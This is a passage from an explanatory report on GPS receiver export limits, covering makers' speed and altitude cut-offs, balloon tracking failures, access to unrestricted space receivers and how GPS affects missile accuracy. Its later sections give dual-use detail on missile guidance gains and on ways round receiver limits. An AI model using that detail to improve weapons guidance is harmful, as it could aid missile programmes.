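A maker also has to decide what to withhold. If the firmware hid only the finished position, an owner could take the raw pseudoranges from the receiver and calculate the position on another computer. Trimble's R7 prevents this by cutting off satellite measurements as well as navigation results. NavCom's *SF-3050 GNSS Product User Guide* describes a similar restriction on both the display and any output the owner could record. Trimble's *Legal information* (2025) explains that the resets in another Trimble receiver, the R10, also stop all logging and data streams, so the owner can't record the flight and read the positions afterwards.

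Resetting is harsher than withholding output, because the receiver has to find the satellites again before it can tell whether it is back within the limits. How long that takes depends on what it still has in memory. u-blox's *NEO-M8* (2025), the data sheet for a family of small receiver modules, lists about 1 second for a start with recent satellite data and 26 seconds or more for a start with none, which is long enough for a rocket moving at 515 m/s to travel 13 km.

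### Two rules and three flights

The two versions of the check differ by one word:

- **Both-conditions rule:** stop if speed > 515 m/s AND altitude > 18,000 m
- **Either-condition rule:** stop if speed > 515 m/s OR altitude > 18,000 m

The table applies them to a weather balloon, a fast jet and a sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments up for a few minutes and then falls back. The example rocket's engine stops at a height of 10 km and a speed of 1,200 m/s, and the rocket then coasts straight up to about 83 km. The figures ignore air resistance and assume that the receiver recovers at once.

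| Flight | Both-conditions rule | Either-condition rule |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifting at 30 km | Works throughout | Stops at 18 km on the way up |
| Jet at 650 m/s and 15 km | Works throughout | Stops |
| Sounding rocket to 83 km | Stops twice, for about a minute each time | Stops for more than four minutes |

Under the both-conditions rule, the receiver works during the whole engine burn and stops at 18 km, where the rocket is still moving at about 1,130 m/s. Gravity slows the rocket below 515 m/s about 63 seconds later, at a height of roughly 70 km. The rocket then exceeds only the altitude threshold, so the receiver may report for about 105 seconds around the top of the flight. The receiver stops again when the rocket passes 515 m/s on the way down, and resumes below 18 km. Under the either-condition rule, the receiver stops during the burn and stays off until the rocket is both below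 18 km and slower than 515 m/s.

Inventek's extra cap of 600 m/s at any altitude would stop the jet's receiver and cut off the rocket's during the burn, but it wouldn't affect the balloon's. Inventek likewise tells its customers that weather balloons should be fine, because no wind will carry them at 1,000 knots, but that sounding rockets won't work.

A receiver with the both-conditions rule can appear to have no limit. In a comment on Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH*, a reader called Shawn wrote that he had launched an amateur rocket to 75,000 feet at two and a half times the speed of sound, and that a GPS receiver costing less than $60 had recorded the entire flight. He concluded that someone had made the shut-off up. But a rocket needs a speed of only about 300 m/s at 60,000 feet to coast to 75,000, so Shawn's rocket probably never exceeded both thresholds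 at once. If his account is accurate, his receiver had no either-condition limit and no cap at 600 m/s, but it could well have had a both-conditions limit that never took effect.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a receiver can fail on a rocket without reaching any limit. Another reader, Pierce Nichols, who had dealt with the problem himself, wrote that ordinary receivers give bizarre data under the vibration and acceleration of a launch, in his experience well before the Doppler shift causes trouble.

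### What the makers publish

Trimble uses the either-condition rule in several product lines, and its descriptions of the rule differ mainly in the speed. The R7 and R10 documents give 1,000 knots, while Trimble's *Legal information* (2026) gives 600 m/s, the speed now in American law, for the SPS series. An undated edition of that page gives 1,000 knots for the same SPS models, so Trimble seems to have updated the figure without changing the hardware. It kept 18,000 m as a separate trigger, so a balloon carrying one of these receivers would lose its position at that altitude, although the law no longer contains that threshold and never applied it on its own.

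By contrast, the Swiss company u-blox lists operational limits of 50,000 m in altitude and 500 m/s in speed in its NEO-M8 data sheet. The speed limit alone keeps such a receiver outside both the old American test and the present one, so u-blox can serve balloonists without legal risk from the altitude. The data sheet gives a typical velocity error of 0.05 m/s, measured at 30 m/s, so measurement error alone would hardly require a margin of 15 m/s below the old threshold. The company may have preferred a round number.

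Quectel, a Chinese module maker, listed limits of 515 m/s and 18,000 m for its LC79D module. JEKTech noticed that the Broadcom chip inside had only the speed limit, and asked whether the data sheet was wrong. Quectel's representative replied that the company had added the altitude limit itself. The chip maker, the module maker and the company selling the finished tracker can therefore each add restrictions. The final buyer gets the strictest version of each limit and may not be able to find out who set it.

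| Receiver | Speed | Altitude | What triggers the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Trimble units at NASA | 400 m/s | 20,000 m | Not recorded |
| Trimble R7 and R10 | 1,000 knots | 18,000 m | Either |
| Trimble SPS series, July 2026 | 600 m/s | 18,000 m | Either |
| Inventek | 1,000 knots | 60,000 feet | Both, or 600 m/s alone |
| u-blox NEO-M8 | 500 m/s | 50,000 m | Not stated |
| Quectel LC79D | 515 m/s | 18,000 m | Either |

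The early units, which a NASA engineer described in his newsgroup post, had a stricter speed limit than the later standard but a looser altitude limit. They would have stayed within the MTCR's figures if exceeding either limit shut them off, but not if shutting off required exceeding both, because a receiver at 19 km and 550 m/s would then have kept working.

Some makers describe the limit without giving its value. NovAtel's advice to slow down includes no number, and neither does the status code in the *SMART-MR10/15 User Manual*, which covers another of its products. NavCom mentions "predetermined values of velocity and altitude" and assures customers that these are far beyond normal operation. That is enough information for a farmer or a surveyor, but a customer planning a balloon flight would have to ask the company or test the receiver to find the limit.

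Receivers from the Belgian company Septentrio also come with restrictions on where they can be sold. SparkFun's *SparkPNT GNSS Flex Module mosaic X5*, a shop page for a board that contains a Septentrio module, describes the module as dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military applications. The page generally prohibits direct or indirect sales to a list of countries because of the risk of diversion. That concern is understandable given how well such modules perform. Septentrio (2026) lists a velocity accuracy of 3 cm/s and up to 100 positions a second for its mosaic-G5 P6. If that accuracy held during a launch, a 3 cm/s error at burnout would move the impact point of a missile with a 300 km range by only about 10 m.

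### Motion settings are a different limit

Many receivers let the owner set the expected type of movement, such as walking, driving or flying. This setting helps the firmware reject bad measurements. If a receiver in a car appears to climb at 50 m/s, the likely cause is a signal that has bounced off a building, and a receiver set for driving can discard the result.

Each setting has its own ceilings. The table gives some of those in *ZED-F9K*, the integration manual for a u-blox receiver.

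| Setting | Maximum altitude | Maximum horizontal speed | Maximum vertical speed | What the firmware checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sea | 500 m | 25 m/s | 5 m/s | Altitude and speed |
| Automotive | 6,000 m | 100 m/s | 15 m/s | Altitude and speed |
| Portable | 12,000 m | 310 m/s | 50 m/s | Altitude and speed |
| Airborne, under 1 g | 80,000 m | 100 m/s | 6,400 m/s | Altitude |
| Airborne, under 4 g | 80,000 m | 500 m/s | 20,000 m/s | Altitude |

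If a result fails the check, the firmware marks the position as invalid. To the owner this looks much like an export limit, because a tracker that was working now gives no position. But the cause is different, and the owner can fix it without anyone's permission by sending a command to switch from "portable" to "airborne".

These ceilings can't be the export limit. The airborne settings list vertical speeds of up to 20,000 m/s, more than twice the speed of a satellite in low orbit, and the firmware doesn't check speed in those settings. Any export limit on speed has to be elsewhere in the firmware. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, written for owners of a tracker with a Trimble receiver, also treats the ceilings and the export limit separately, repeating Trimble's text on the export limit before advising owners to choose the "AIR" mode for aviation.

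A maker could avoid the confusion by selling every receiver in its airborne setting, but most customers would get worse results. The u-blox manual warns that settings for high acceleration can make the reported position scatter more, because the firmware has to accept sudden movements that it would otherwise reject as errors. A ground setting suits balloons poorly, but it is a sensible default because most receivers are used on the ground.

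### The balloons that lost their position

Amateur balloonists and student groups send instruments to 30 km or more, where the balloon bursts and the payload comes down by parachute. They usually rely on GPS to record the flight and find the payload afterwards. Several have described on product forums how their receivers stopped working partway through the flight.

In the forum thread *GPS Modules not tracking above 12.5km in altitude*, a balloonist called trizzle described flying two boards with u-blox NEO-M9N modules, one with a built-in antenna and one with an external antenna. Both stopped tracking at about 12.5 km. Trizzle had bought them because the data sheet listed a limit of 50 km, and noted that they failed well below even the usual 18 km limit. A forum member called Paul replied that he had flown u-blox modules to 30 km and beyond several times, changing only the motion setting,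 to "airborne" with accelerations under 1 g.

*GPS module needed for HAB* describes several GP635 modules bought for school balloon projects because they were rated "<50000m". The module froze at 12,099 m, which left students without altitude data to draw conclusions from, and the buyer felt cheated. In *GPS Module VK2828U7G5LF* (2017), another balloonist reported a module that had a maximum altitude of about 38,000 feet (11.6 km), although its data sheet also claimed 50 km.

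Two other modules failed at 10 km. In a reply in *ZOE-M8Q GPS-15193*, the owner of an XA1110 said it stopped reporting when the balloon passed 10,000 m and resumed when the payload fell back below that height. The owner was told that the module has a normal mode that works up to 10,000 m and a balloon mode that works up to 80,000 m. In *L86 Baloon mode*, a research group said its supplier had promised that the Quectel L86 would work above 80 km, but the reported altitude stuck at 9,999.7 m. The group asked how to turn on balloon mode and whether it had to do so before every flight.

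All five failures happened between about 10 and 12.5 km. Export limits of 18 km and 515 m/s can't explain them, since the balloons were well below that height and moving at a small fraction of that speed. The heights fit the ceilings of ground settings much better. In two cases the replies pointed to a setting that the owner hadn't changed, and the others show the same pattern. These cases come from forum posts, which are not a survey and probably overrepresent beginners. Still, the usual story that CoCom limits cut off balloonists' receivers needs some correction, because the more likely cause in these cases was a default setting combined with a data sheet that listed the ceiling of another mode.

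One reply in the L86 thread spread the confusion by saying that an international convention restricts all commercial modules. No such rule stops a receiver at 10 km, and a reader who believed the reply might have stopped looking for the command that would fix the problem.

Receivers that froze their altitude reading were arguably worse than those that stopped reporting a position. A missing position is obvious, but if a module keeps sending 12,099 m, the reading looks valid to the flight computer. A computer that uses altitude to decide when to release a parachute or switch on a camera will then act on an outdated height.

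Some balloonists do run into the export limit itself. Roadpost's *inReach Maximum GPS Operational Altitude*, a support page for a brand of satellite tracker, gives 18,000 m as the highest altitude the devices will report and cites CoCom as the reason. The page summarizes the rule as applying only when speed and altitude are both excessive, which never happens on a balloon, but the tracker stops on altitude alone. Nichols, the commenter on Make's article, wrote that balloonists keep a list of receivers that stop only when both limits are exceeded. They have had to compile it themselves because data sheets often leave out how the speed and altitude limits combine.

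### How makers responded

Users of u-blox modules and others with a balloon mode could solve the problem by changing a setting. Inventek produced a special version of its firmware. Quectel had a more revealing exchange with a customer who wasn't using a balloon.

That customer, mag, in *LG290P altitude limit*, carried a personal location tracker on holiday flights. Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 km and the LG290P module stopped at 10,000 m, so every trip left a gap in the record. Quectel's representative first explained the "CoCom limits", attributing them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control agreement that succeeded CoCom. The representative correctly stated the both-conditions rule, with 18,288 m and 515 m/s, but an airliner at 11 km exceeds neither figure, so the rule did not cause the gaps. The representative then said that the hardware could probably work higher and that the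 restriction might be in the software. Quectel later sent mag test firmware meant to raise the ceiling.

Quectel could lift this ceiling with a firmware update because it had chosen the ceiling itself. It had no module without the 18,000 m limit to offer JEKTech, although the export texts don't require that limit either, as long as the speed limit stays in place. The two customers asked Quectel to relax different restrictions, and the speed-and-altitude test allows both changes.

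### Why go further than the law?

No manufacturer quoted here fully explains why its receivers stop at either the speed limit or the altitude limit when the law said "and". Quectel came closest when it told JEKTech that it had added the altitude limit because positioning was intermittent beyond the limits. This is an engineering reason rather than a legal one, but a receiver that keeps resetting would probably show the same symptom. A limit deeper in the firmware may have caused the instability that Quectel was trying to hide.

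Legal caution is the more general explanation. A receiver that stops working at either threshold passes the test whether an official reads the rule as "and" or as "or". Nichols thought it was unclear which reading the rules required, and a company with an export business to protect had more reason than a hobbyist to assume the stricter one.

Makers of the stricter design also didn't have to change their firmware when the law changed, because a receiver that stopped at 1,000 knots at any altitude was already below the new threshold of 600 m/s. An airborne receiver that stopped only when it exceeded both the speed and altitude limits needed a new cap or a licence.

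A maker has to weigh these advantages against the sales it loses. Trimble must lose very few, since surveyors and construction crews don't work at 18 km. u-blox has more to lose because its general-purpose modules go into all kinds of products, and it advertises a limit of 50 km. The different limits make sense if each company weighed the same legal risk against its own customers' needs.

That calculation mostly leaves out the people the limit harms. A school with one balloon buys one or two modules and learns about the altitude ceiling when the data stop. It has little influence over a manufacturer that sells to surveyors, and the export authorities have no reason to intervene, because a receiver that does less than the law allows breaks no rule. Mag had more leverage than most, because airline passengers are a large market and, according to the first message in the thread, Quectel's competitors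 already offered ceilings of 18 to 80 km.

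## Who can get a receiver without the limit?

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 15 times the cut-off speed, so satellite builders need receivers without the limit. Manufacturers have been able to supply them since at least the early 1990s, when a NASA team only had to promise not to export its receivers. By about 2010, university groups were flying commercial boards with the limit removed and writing their own receivers. Today a satellite company can order a receiver that works in orbit for a few thousand euros, subject to export checks. University engineers have also published the code for one such receiver.

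### The early 1990s

GPS receivers were in orbit years before anyone proposed a limit of 515 m/s. In *Overview of Space-Capable Global Navigation Satellite Systems Receivers*, Gill, Morton and colleagues (2023) trace the first one to the Landsat-4 satellite in 1982 and cite a 1992 survey that covered 18 models. The American companies Magnavox and Motorola built some of the early ones specially for government missions.

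A team that wanted to use an ordinary commercial receiver in orbit had to get the limit removed. The NASA engineer who posted the photocopied account of the limit's origin was on a team that needed receivers for low Earth orbit. To get them without the limit from Trimble and from Ashtech, another American maker, the team only had to promise not to export them.

By 1996 at least one manufacturer was advertising a similar arrangement. Green (1996), in *Export laws don't just affect crypto*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, described the specification sheet of a receiver that worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. The small print listed options for higher altitudes and speeds up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour "in the U.S." That is about 12.9 km/s, more than the 11.2 km/s needed to escape Earth's gravity, so in practice the option removed the speed limit.

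Green didn't name the manufacturer, and he was using the example to complain about export law. Still, the offer fits both the NASA engineer's experience and the rules of the time, which applied only to exports.

### University satellites around 2010

Universities had begun to build CubeSats, small satellites made up of standard 10 cm cubes, and many wanted GPS on board. They were the next group to need unrestricted receivers, a much larger group than the previous one and with less money.

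One way to get a receiver without the limits was to ask the manufacturer. CanX-2, the first CubeSat with a multi-frequency receiver, flew in 2008 with an off-the-shelf NovAtel board. *Demonstration of a Space Capable Miniature Dual Frequency GNSS Receiver* (Lightsey, Humphreys and colleagues, 2014) reports that the only modification was a firmware update from the vendor that removed the speed and altitude limits. The board produced positions accurate to about 30 m in orbit. Another small satellite, PSSCT-2, used a commercial NovAtel receiver in 2011.

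Lightsey and colleagues, at the University of Texas and Cornell, built their own receiver, called FOTON. They assembled commercial components on three custom circuit boards and adapted the software of a receiver they had developed for use on the ground. The hardware digitises the satellite signals, and software does all the remaining processing, including finding and tracking each signal and calculating the position. FOTON can follow Doppler shifts of up to 45 kHz, equivalent to a range rate of roughly 8.6 km/s. It flew on a sounding rocket in 2012.

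The team complained that makers sold too few commercial boards for use in spacecraft to give those customers much support, and that customers could change only what the vendor's software interface allowed. These problems, more than the export limit, led the team to build its own receiver. But a group that builds its own receiver also decides what limits the receiver has. The skill to do this was spreading elsewhere. For example, *Design and implementation of a novel multi-constellation FPGA-based dual frequency GNSS receiver* (Avanzi, 2012) describes a doctoral project at the University of Bologna to design a space receiver.

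### What satellite builders can buy now

Gill and colleagues count 57 receiver models that have flown in space or that their makers describe as suitable for it. American models are by far the most numerous, and India entered the market later with several. The survey leaves out receivers designed for launch vehicles and sounding rockets, but mentions that the Indian company Accord makes those too. NASA rates GPS receivers for small satellites at 7 to 9 on its nine-step scale of technical maturity, where 9 means proven in flight.

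Some of these products are ordinary boards without the speed limit. NovAtel's *OEM719* data sheet lists a velocity limit of 515 m/s for the standard board. The satellite company GomSpace sells a kit based on that board. Its *Customised Dual-Frequency NovAtel OEM-719 GPS kit for nanosatellites* advertises "No COCOM limitations" and warns that export restrictions may apply in some markets. *A low-cost commercial off-the-shelf GNSS receiver for space* describes a satellite payload board that uses cheap commercial receivers, with firmware that lets them report positions in orbit.

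Other makers design their receivers for orbit from the start. A receiver from the European company Spacemanic weighs 25 g and works at up to 10 km/s, according to SatNow's *SM-GNSS-MSP430-SKTRQ*. SENyT's *Q SERIES Datasheet* (2023) lists an Argentine university group's CubeSat receiver as rated for altitudes of about 200 to 2,000 km and speeds below 15 km/s.

The first row of the table gives the price of an ordinary speed-limited board that SparkFun sells to hobbyists. The 2014 figures are from Lightsey and colleagues, and the last two rows are from *GPSRM 1 Kit* on SatCatalog and *piNAV-NG* on satsearch, two marketplaces for satellite parts.

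| Receiver | Year of price | Frequencies | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| u-blox NEO-F10N board, limited to 500 m/s | Undated | Two | $41.50 |
| Commercial board adapted for space | 2014 | Two | $10,000 |
| FOTON | 2014 | Two | $30,000 |
| BlackJack, a high-reliability space receiver | 2014 | Two | $200,000 |
| Pumpkin GPSRM 1, a CubeSat kit with an OEM719 | 2021 | One in the basic version | $7,980–14,480 |
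| piNAV-NG, a Czech CubeSat receiver | 2026 | One | €2,490–5,900 |

The cheapest space receiver costs about 60 times as much as the hobbyist's board, but most of that difference probably has little to do with the limit. Space receivers sell in tiny numbers, and their makers have to test them for vibration, vacuum and radiation. BlackJack tolerates ten times as much radiation as FOTON, which helps explain its price. Prices have not fallen sharply. The Pumpkin kit costs about as much as an adapted commercial board did in 2014, and the piNAV-NG is cheaper partly because it uses a single frequency.

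The piNAV-NG can also be ordered one unit at a time, and delivery takes two to four weeks. The maker sells cheaper engineering models with a "software limitation" that SatCatalog's *piNAV-NG* does not specify, so firmware restrictions can also separate cheap versions of a product from expensive ones.

### The conditions of sale

A satellite builder who can afford a receiver still has to pass export checks. The piNAV-NG's listing marks it as a dual-use product. satsearch's *Smallsat and CubeSat GPS receivers on the market* (2019) advises designers to ask suppliers whether they can serve them before testing a receiver, because the restrictions often depend on the end user. That advice is sound, but the article wrongly presents 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots as a ban on navigation output. Those figures were an export test, which the United States had already dropped.

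The conditions for American receivers depend heavily on the destination. The spacecraft entries that took effect in 2014 require a licence for every country except Canada, although close allies can qualify for an exception, according to slides by Kevin Wolf, then in charge of export administration at the Commerce Department. The rules also cover foreign products with American parts. A foreign satellite can usually be re-exported without American permission if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, but for China and certain other countries the allowance is zero.

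The State Department has also relaxed its treatment of receivers it still classifies as munitions. Adding one to a commercial satellite used to bring the whole satellite under the department's rules. Inside GNSS reports that a later revision ended this for receivers that are an integral part of a larger product before export.

Some manufacturers restrict where their receivers can go more strictly than how fast they can travel. According to SparkFun's copy of its list, Septentrio forbids customers to resell its modules to countries including Singapore, Taiwan, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, in addition to countries under sanctions. A buyer in Singapore may therefore be unable to get a Septentrio module at all, whatever its speed limit.

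Small buyers can have trouble even inside the United States. In the forum thread *GPS Selection*, someone building a CubeSat asked SparkFun for an "unlocked" GPS receiver at short notice. SparkFun replied that it had none because "we're not licensed to carry them", and that the customer would probably have to go through a government agency. Export law doesn't require a licence for a sale within the country, so SparkFun may have meant the manufacturer's permission, or the licences it would need to serve customers abroad.

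### Supply outside American control

In the early 1990s, GPS and Russia's GLONASS were the only global satellite navigation systems, and American companies were the main source of civilian receivers. Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou have since joined them, and many receivers use all four. NovAtel's *OEM719 Receiver Overview* lists signals from all four and from India's and Japan's regional systems.

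The extra satellites affect the supply of receivers. A country with its own navigation system has reason to build up its own receiver industry, and the United States has much less control over that industry's exports. The satellites do not weaken the limit in an existing receiver, because the check uses only the final speed and altitude.

China is the most important supplier outside the MTCR, which has never admitted it. Taiwan is not a member either, though it has its own export controls, and Gill and colleagues cite several modules from there. India joined only in 2016. Makers outside the MTCR may still include the limit. For example, the LC79D, made by the Chinese company Quectel, is limited to 515 m/s. A company that sells modules around the world has a commercial reason to build one version that won't raise export questions in any country.

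MTCR membership alone does not determine which governments apply the speed test. Some European Union countries do not belong to the MTCR, but they share the Union's common control list, which, according to Gill and colleagues, also uses 600 m/s.

Published software is harder to control than foreign hardware. Kim, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Assisted Snapshot GNSS Position, Navigation, and Timing for LEO Satellites*, used an open-source software receiver from the University of Colorado Boulder that runs on a general-purpose processor connected to a radio chip. In tests with simulated signals for a low orbit, it found the satellites and computed positions without difficulty. A simulation is less demanding than a real flight, and the software needs too much power to run continuously on a small satellite. But it has no speed limit unless its developers or users write one, and American export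 rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain.

People outside universities are interested too. In *GPS limits (2020)*, a discussion among radio amateurs, Phil Karn pointed out that a radio receiver sold to hobbyists also contains an open GPS receiver.

A firmware check in a commercial receiver is not secure either, because a skilled enough owner can remove or avoid it. Gill and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing the use of mass-market receivers in space. They list legal constraints as one of three obstacles, along with weak commercial demand and the cost of testing, and say that removing the velocity limits would solve the problem technically. But a receiver without the check will not necessarily work in orbit. It must also search a wider range of Doppler shifts, and many ordinary models search only for those expected on the ground.

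### Prosecutions

A limited search of published export cases found no prosecution or penalty for selling, exporting or modifying a civilian receiver without the speed limit. The closest case is an American indictment over an alleged plan to smuggle military goods to China, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese, British Nationals Offered Millions to Buy Controlled Goods for China* (2025). One of the accused asked about hand-held GPS devices in February 2025, after offering $50,000 for a Stinger missile and $2 million for an air defence radar. The following month he discussed a device for loading encryption keys. This suggests he was interested in military rather than civilian receivers, because military receivers use encrypted signals. The report does not mention a speed limit.

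The authorities do prosecute people over other missile components. WorldECR's *US electronics broker pleads guilty to attempted illegal tech export to China* (2025) reports that the owner of an electronics resale business in North Carolina pleaded guilty in February 2025 to attempting to export accelerometers to China without a licence. He had bought 100 of them from an American company, and their uses include missile guidance. The authorities also prosecute small cases. A U.S. Department of Commerce list of major cases (2009) includes a man who pleaded guilty after exporting seven thermal cameras to South Korea, an American ally.

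Prosecutors who took up a case over seven cameras would presumably also take up one over a batch of unrestricted receivers sent to a missile programme. Still, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has broken the rule. The U.S. Department of Justice describes its published list as a selection, and a prosecutor with a smuggling case might not mention the receiver's speed limit. Some people can also get an unrestricted receiver without breaking an export rule, such as an American who changes the firmware at home and never exports the device, or an engineer abroad who writes a receiver from scratch.

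### Has the limit lasted?

Who can get one depends on whether "the limit" means the rule in export law, the check in ordinary products, or the difficulty of getting a receiver without that check.

The rule has lasted for about three decades. A speed test was in the MTCR's annex by 1994 and is still in American and European law, though the threshold is now 600 m/s instead of 515 and the altitude condition is gone. Kim's 2022 slides quote a presidential directive that calls for reducing or eliminating unnecessary export controls on the global use of civil GPS, as long as this doesn't compromise national security. In the same slides, Kim expected no further review of the Munitions List category that contains military receivers for several years. A threshold can stay in the lists for a long time without anyone actively defending it.

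The check has lasted in ordinary products, sometimes with a lower speed limit than the law required. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still describe speed and altitude limits in many conventional receivers. The OEM719 keeps the old limit of 515 m/s, although the threshold in American law is now 600 m/s. u-blox raised the altitude limit from 50 km in its NEO-M8 to 80 km in the NEO-F10N but left the speed limit at 500 m/s. Nobody has published a census of receivers, so the share with the check is unknown, and receivers whose makers don't mention limits may have none. But makers that publish figures have had little reason to change them, because the check costs almost nothing and hardly any customers notice it.

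Receivers without the limit have become much easier to get. In the early 1990s, a foreign university that wanted one depended on an American manufacturer and the US government. By 2012, a university with good engineers could develop its own, and today it can start from published code. The limit is at most an inconvenience for a government with an aerospace industry.

Finished units are still uncommon. SkyFox Labs, the maker of the piNAV-NG, has delivered a little over 50 piNAV receivers since 2015, and NewSpace Systems' *GPS Receiver* (2020) data sheet reports just over 30 deliveries of its two models. Sellers with so few customers can ask each one what the receiver is for, so a buyer with a bad reason and no engineering skills will find it harder to get one. Makers don't publish their refusals, so the number of such buyers they have turned away is unknown.

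## Did the limit keep satellite navigation out of missiles and drones?

Russia has fired thousands of satellite-guided drones and cruise missiles at Ukraine, and investigators regularly find civilian electronics in the wreckage. The receiver limit did not prevent this because almost all of these weapons fly too slowly and too low to trigger it. It could hinder only ballistic missiles and a few other very fast weapons. Its value so depends on how much accuracy a ballistic missile gains from GPS, and the crude missiles that most worried governments in the 1990s gained little.

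### What a Scud gains from GPS

The Scud B, a Soviet missile, carries 1,000 kg about 300 km. In 1995, most guided ballistic missiles in developing countries were derived from it. Its guidance is simple. Before launch, a computer on the ground calculates the speed the missile needs to reach its target. In flight, an accelerometer tracks the missile's speed along its long axis, and the engine's fuel valves close when the missile reaches the calculated speed.

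Pace and colleagues estimated that such a missile has a CEP, the radius within which half the shots land, of 730 m. The table gives their breakdown of the errors.

| Source of error | Along the flight path | Across the flight path |
|---|---|---|
| Position and alignment at launch | 100 m | 300 m |
| Accelerometers in flight | 100 m | 200 m |
| Gyroscopes in flight | 100 m | 200 m |
| Alignment in flight | 100 m | 200 m |
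| Engine cut-off | 400 m | 100 m |
| Re-entry | 440 m | 360 m |
| Location of the target | 100 m | 100 m |
| Combined | 640 m | 600 m |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest ones dominate. A common approximation then multiplies the sum of the two combined errors by 0.59:

CEP ≈ 0.59 × (640 + 600) ≈ 730 m

For the GPS-guided version, Pace and colleagues assumed that the receiver corrects all the navigation errors that build up before the engine stops. They called this "a generous assumption" and made it in order to look at the worst case. It removes the first four rows of the table and leaves about 600 m along the flight path and 390 m across it:

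CEP ≈ 0.59 × (600 + 390) ≈ 580 m

This matches the study's finding that GPS improves a Scud's accuracy by about 20%. The remaining errors come mostly from small variations in when the engine stops and in its thrust as it stops, and from wind and air density during the warhead's descent. Knowing the missile's speed more precisely doesn't correct these errors. For the No Dong 1, a North Korean missile with a range of 1,000 km, the study found that GPS would reduce the CEP by about 25%, from 1,850 m to roughly 1,400 m.

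A 20% smaller CEP makes a missile about one and a half times as likely to hit a small target, because the chance of a hit rises roughly with the inverse square of the CEP. But that chance is still tiny when half the shots land more than 700 m away. Pace and colleagues concluded that GPS would improve these missiles "to no appreciable effect". To do much better, a country would also need small extra engines to fine-tune the speed, a warhead that re-enters more predictably and a more exact location for the target. With all of these, the GPS-guided Scud's CEP would fall by about another 40%, to around 350 m. Pace and colleagues thought such improvements might be beyond many developing countries for some time.

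Even with the limit, a missile could still get some of the 20% gain. Part of the launch error is uncertainty about the launcher's position, which any civilian receiver on a parked truck can reduce. In flight, a receiver that shuts off only when both the speed and altitude limits are exceeded works for most of the engine burn. A guidance system could use those readings to correct its own sensors, then rely on the sensors alone for the rest of the burn. A receiver that shuts off on speed alone does so much earlier, so this stricter rule blocks more of the already small gain.

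### Better missiles gain more

Long-range missiles have more to gain from satellite navigation because the same sensor error causes a much larger miss. Range rises with the square of speed, so a small percentage error in speed becomes twice that percentage in range. Pace and colleagues considered an accelerometer with an error of 130 parts per million, a figure from the MTCR's control guidelines. On a 600 km missile, this error moves the point of impact by about 150 m. On a 10,000 km missile, which burns out at around 7 km/s, it produces a speed error of about 1 m/s, and the warhead lands about 1,900 m off target.

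Civilian GPS would have cut that 1,900 m to about a third, even in 1995, when the United States still degraded the signal. GPS would also have made the missile easier to aim. At 10,000 km, an error of one arc-second (1/3,600 of a degree) in the launch direction moves the impact point about 30 m sideways, so an accurate missile without GPS needs very careful alignment on the ground.

But the countries that build such missiles have the least need for a civilian receiver. The Soviet Union built them without GPS. Pace and colleagues observe that a new nuclear power with a few warheads could do enormous damage even if each one missed its aim point by more than a few hundred metres. And a country that can build a rocket with a range of 10,000 km can probably build a receiver or find a foreign supplier.

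The limit could matter most for missiles between these extremes. The study described a hypothetical advanced mobile missile that carries 500 kg over 600 km, with a warhead section that separates from the booster and controls its own attitude. Its CEP is 600 m without GPS, about 215 m with degraded civilian GPS, and about 160 m with the undegraded civilian signal. Reducing the CEP from 600 m to 215 m makes a hit on a small target nearly eight times as likely.

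The receiver limit would almost completely block the use of GPS to correct a missile warhead's speed. Pace and colleagues recommend taking the GPS measurement after the engine stops, because hard acceleration disturbs the receiver's velocity reading, and then correcting the warhead's speed with a small thruster. By then the missile is travelling at about 2,400 m/s, well above 18 km, so every version of the limit would shut the receiver off. The limit's effect therefore depends on how many countries could build the separating warhead and the thruster but could not obtain an unrestricted receiver.

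### Weapons that never reach the limit

Cruise missiles depend on satellite navigation far more than ballistic missiles do. In the mid-1990s, Gormley and McMahon, two analysts of cruise missile proliferation, pointed out that developing countries' ballistic missiles could use satellite corrections only until engine cut-off, while a cruise missile could use them all the way to the target. They expected that, even with GPS, those ballistic missiles would have a circular error probable (the radius around the target within which half of them land) of 200 to 300 m at best for the foreseeable future.

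Before GPS, a long flight was a serious problem for a cheap cruise missile. It had to rely on an inertial navigation system, a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that tracks movement without outside signals. Small errors in these sensors add up. Pace and colleagues compared three systems with the civilian GPS of the time, which had a 95% horizontal accuracy of 100 m:

| Drift of the inertial system | Availability to a developing country in 1995 | Time until its error exceeds that of GPS |
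|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees an hour | Easy to better | Almost immediately |
| 1 degree an hour | Close to the best it could buy legally | About 2 minutes |
| 0.1 degrees an hour | Under export restrictions | About 10 minutes |

A subsonic cruise missile covers less than 30 km in two minutes and about 140 km in ten, so a long-range one flies long enough to need good gyroscopes if it navigates by inertial guidance alone. Export restrictions on those gyroscopes had kept many countries from getting accurate long-range cruise missiles, and GPS offered a way around the restrictions. According to Gormley and McMahon, a relatively accurate inertial system for an airliner cost about $150,000, but a system costing about $50,000 could be corrected using satellite signals. A five-channel GPS receiver on a small board cost $450, or $250 in bulk.

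This guidance was accurate enough for many targets. Pace and colleagues modelled a cruise missile that dives almost vertically with 125 kg of explosive. The degraded civilian signal was enough for larger fixed targets, such as ports, warehouses and airfields. For a single building, the missile needed either more accurate navigation or help from a nearby reference station. The United States stopped degrading the signal in May 2000, and since then an ordinary receiver has been accurate enough, by the study's estimates, for a good chance of destroying a wooden building.

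The study described GPS-guided cruise missiles as likely to be "the most significant future threat" from hostile use of GPS. It also noted that they would need other things, including efficient engines and a way past air defences, and concluded that GPS made missile proliferation easier but did not drive it. Still, the navigation limit exempted cruise missiles, so it left the most dangerous use unrestricted.

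Cruise missiles also cost much less than ballistic missiles. Gormley and McMahon cite a US Army estimate that $50 million would buy at least 100 cruise missiles, but only 15 ballistic missiles and three launchers. If the receiver limit did hinder a programme that wanted accurate ballistic missiles, the programme could turn to cruise missiles, for which an unmodified receiver was good enough.

### Civilian parts in drones and cruise missiles

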